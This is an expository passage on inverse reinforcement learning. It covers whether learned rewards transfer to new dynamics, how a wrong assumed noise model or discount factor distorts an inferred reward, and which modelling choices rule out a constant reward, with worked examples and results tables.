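Sometimes the observer has recordings from only one environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics if both the true and the learned reward depend only on the state and the original environment links its states in a suitable way. They also prove a converse, that a learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

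They tested this by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in a modified version of that environment. In one task, they moved a maze wall to block the old route to the goal. In another, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, which had learned to run forward. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

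| What carried over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Learned reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Learned reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy imitated in the first environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the reward on states did almost as well as the true reward. The reward on states and actions encouraged the agent to take the old, blocked route, as we would expect if that reward had mostly copied the policy. The result for the ant is less impressive, because the reward on states achieved only about 40% of the true reward's score.

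Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. An earlier adversarial method with the same restriction scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. The restriction can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the reward that depended only on states scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the reward that depended on both states and actions.

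Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to new dynamics or a new discount factor, even if the model describes the agent perfectly. Their result is consistent with the 2017 theorem because they allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state. The theorem's guarantee therefore comes from considering only rewards that depend on the state alone, a restriction that cannot be justified from the recording.

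Kang shows that a reward on states can also remain ambiguous when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one button always leads to Middle and the other leads to Left or Right with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for Right and subtracting 1 from the reward for Left leaves the random button's average reward unchanged, so the agent behaves as before. We therefore can't tell from its behavior in this building whether it prefers Left or Right, or predict what it would do in a building where it could choose between them. Newer versions of adversarial IRL replace the observed next state in the shaping term with an average over possible next states. Kang points out that this makes the method compatible with random environments but does not remove the ambiguity.

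### Wrong assumptions about noise and patience

Another check is to change the assumed noise model. Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but infers an agent's reward using the wrong model of its behavior. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

If the model is wrong in any way, an observer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee of inferring either the correct optimal policies or the correct full ranking of policies. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the correct optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But the full ranking is guaranteed only if any error in the model is limited to the parameter β. For the maximum causal entropy model, the full ranking is likewise guaranteed only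 if any error is limited to the weight on entropy.

With three rooms, an observer can get the ranking wrong. Suppose the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are 0, 0.9 and 1, and the agent goes Right 80% of the time and to each other room 10% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that Right is worth 2.08 more than either of the others. The observer correctly identifies the best room but wrongly concludes that Middle is no better than Left. If Right closed, this observer would predict that the agent is indifferent between the remaining rooms, although it prefers Middle.

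*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large such errors can be. It defines a distance between two rewards that is 0 if they rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A constant reward is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that makes some policies better than others, so an error of 0.5 is as large as the error from inferring a constant reward.

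They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities, but an error in β again does no harm. The later paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise warns that a small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward.

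In the two-room example, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.91 but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer sees the agent go Right 90% of the time and infers a reward of 396 for each move to Right and −437.56 for being there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move to Right gains 396 and loses 393.80 one step later, and the net gain of 2.20 explains the behaviour. With the true discount factor, the later loss is 398.18, so the move has a net loss of 2.18. A machine that used this reward with the correct discount factor would go Left.

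The example depends on very large rewards that almost cancel. If the observer allows only rewards for rooms, the same mistake changes the inferred y − x from 2.41 to 2.44. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results. But the observer must then assume that the restriction is correct.

More realistic errors in the discount factor γ can matter when rewards are further away. If an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize five steps later, the prize is worth 1.69 with γ = 0.9 and 3.05 with γ = 0.8. The 2024 paper points out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably.

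Rewards close to a constant are also hard to tell apart. The rewards (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0) express opposite preferences, but a soft-optimal agent goes Right 50.02% of the time under one and 49.98% under the other. An observer would need about five million choices to bring the standard error down to the size of either deviation from 50%. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, almost identical policies can come from rewards that are far apart. An observer using a noise model can therefore tell that an agent is close to indifferent without being able to tell reliably which option it prefers.

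Simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the wrong model can also do harm in less extreme cases. They compared an observer who knew how each simulated agent was irrational with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted agent in a grid went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. The Boltzmann observer would infer that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

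### What each device depends on

For each device, the table lists the choice that rules out the constant reward or makes it unlikely, and a check that can expose that choice.

| Device | What counts against the constant reward | The observer's free choice | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality or uniqueness | A ban on ties | Which actions count as different, and what rewards may depend on | Add a duplicate action; exchange the buttons |
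| Margin with a magnitude penalty | The lead over other actions | The form and weight of the penalty, and where it measures size from | Add a duplicate action; move the zero point |
| Maximum margin planning | The loss for departing from the demonstration | The loss function | Count wrong buttons instead of wrong rooms |
| Maximum-entropy model | Choices that differ from random ones | The list of actions and their weights | Add a duplicate action; change the noise model |
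| Continuous prior | Zero probability for exact ties | The decision to use a continuous prior | Give the constant reward a positive probability |
| Prior that includes the constant reward | Choices that a preference predicts better | The width of the prior on preferences | Widen or narrow the prior |
| Simplicity prior | A goal that saves more bits than it costs | The language and the assumed planner | Change the language; allow other planners |
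| Comparison of agents and devices | A goal that predicts better than a habit | The lists of goals and habits | Add a goal that copies the behaviour |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Choices that a goal predicts better than chance | The variables that goals may depend on | Let goals depend on actions; add a duplicate action |
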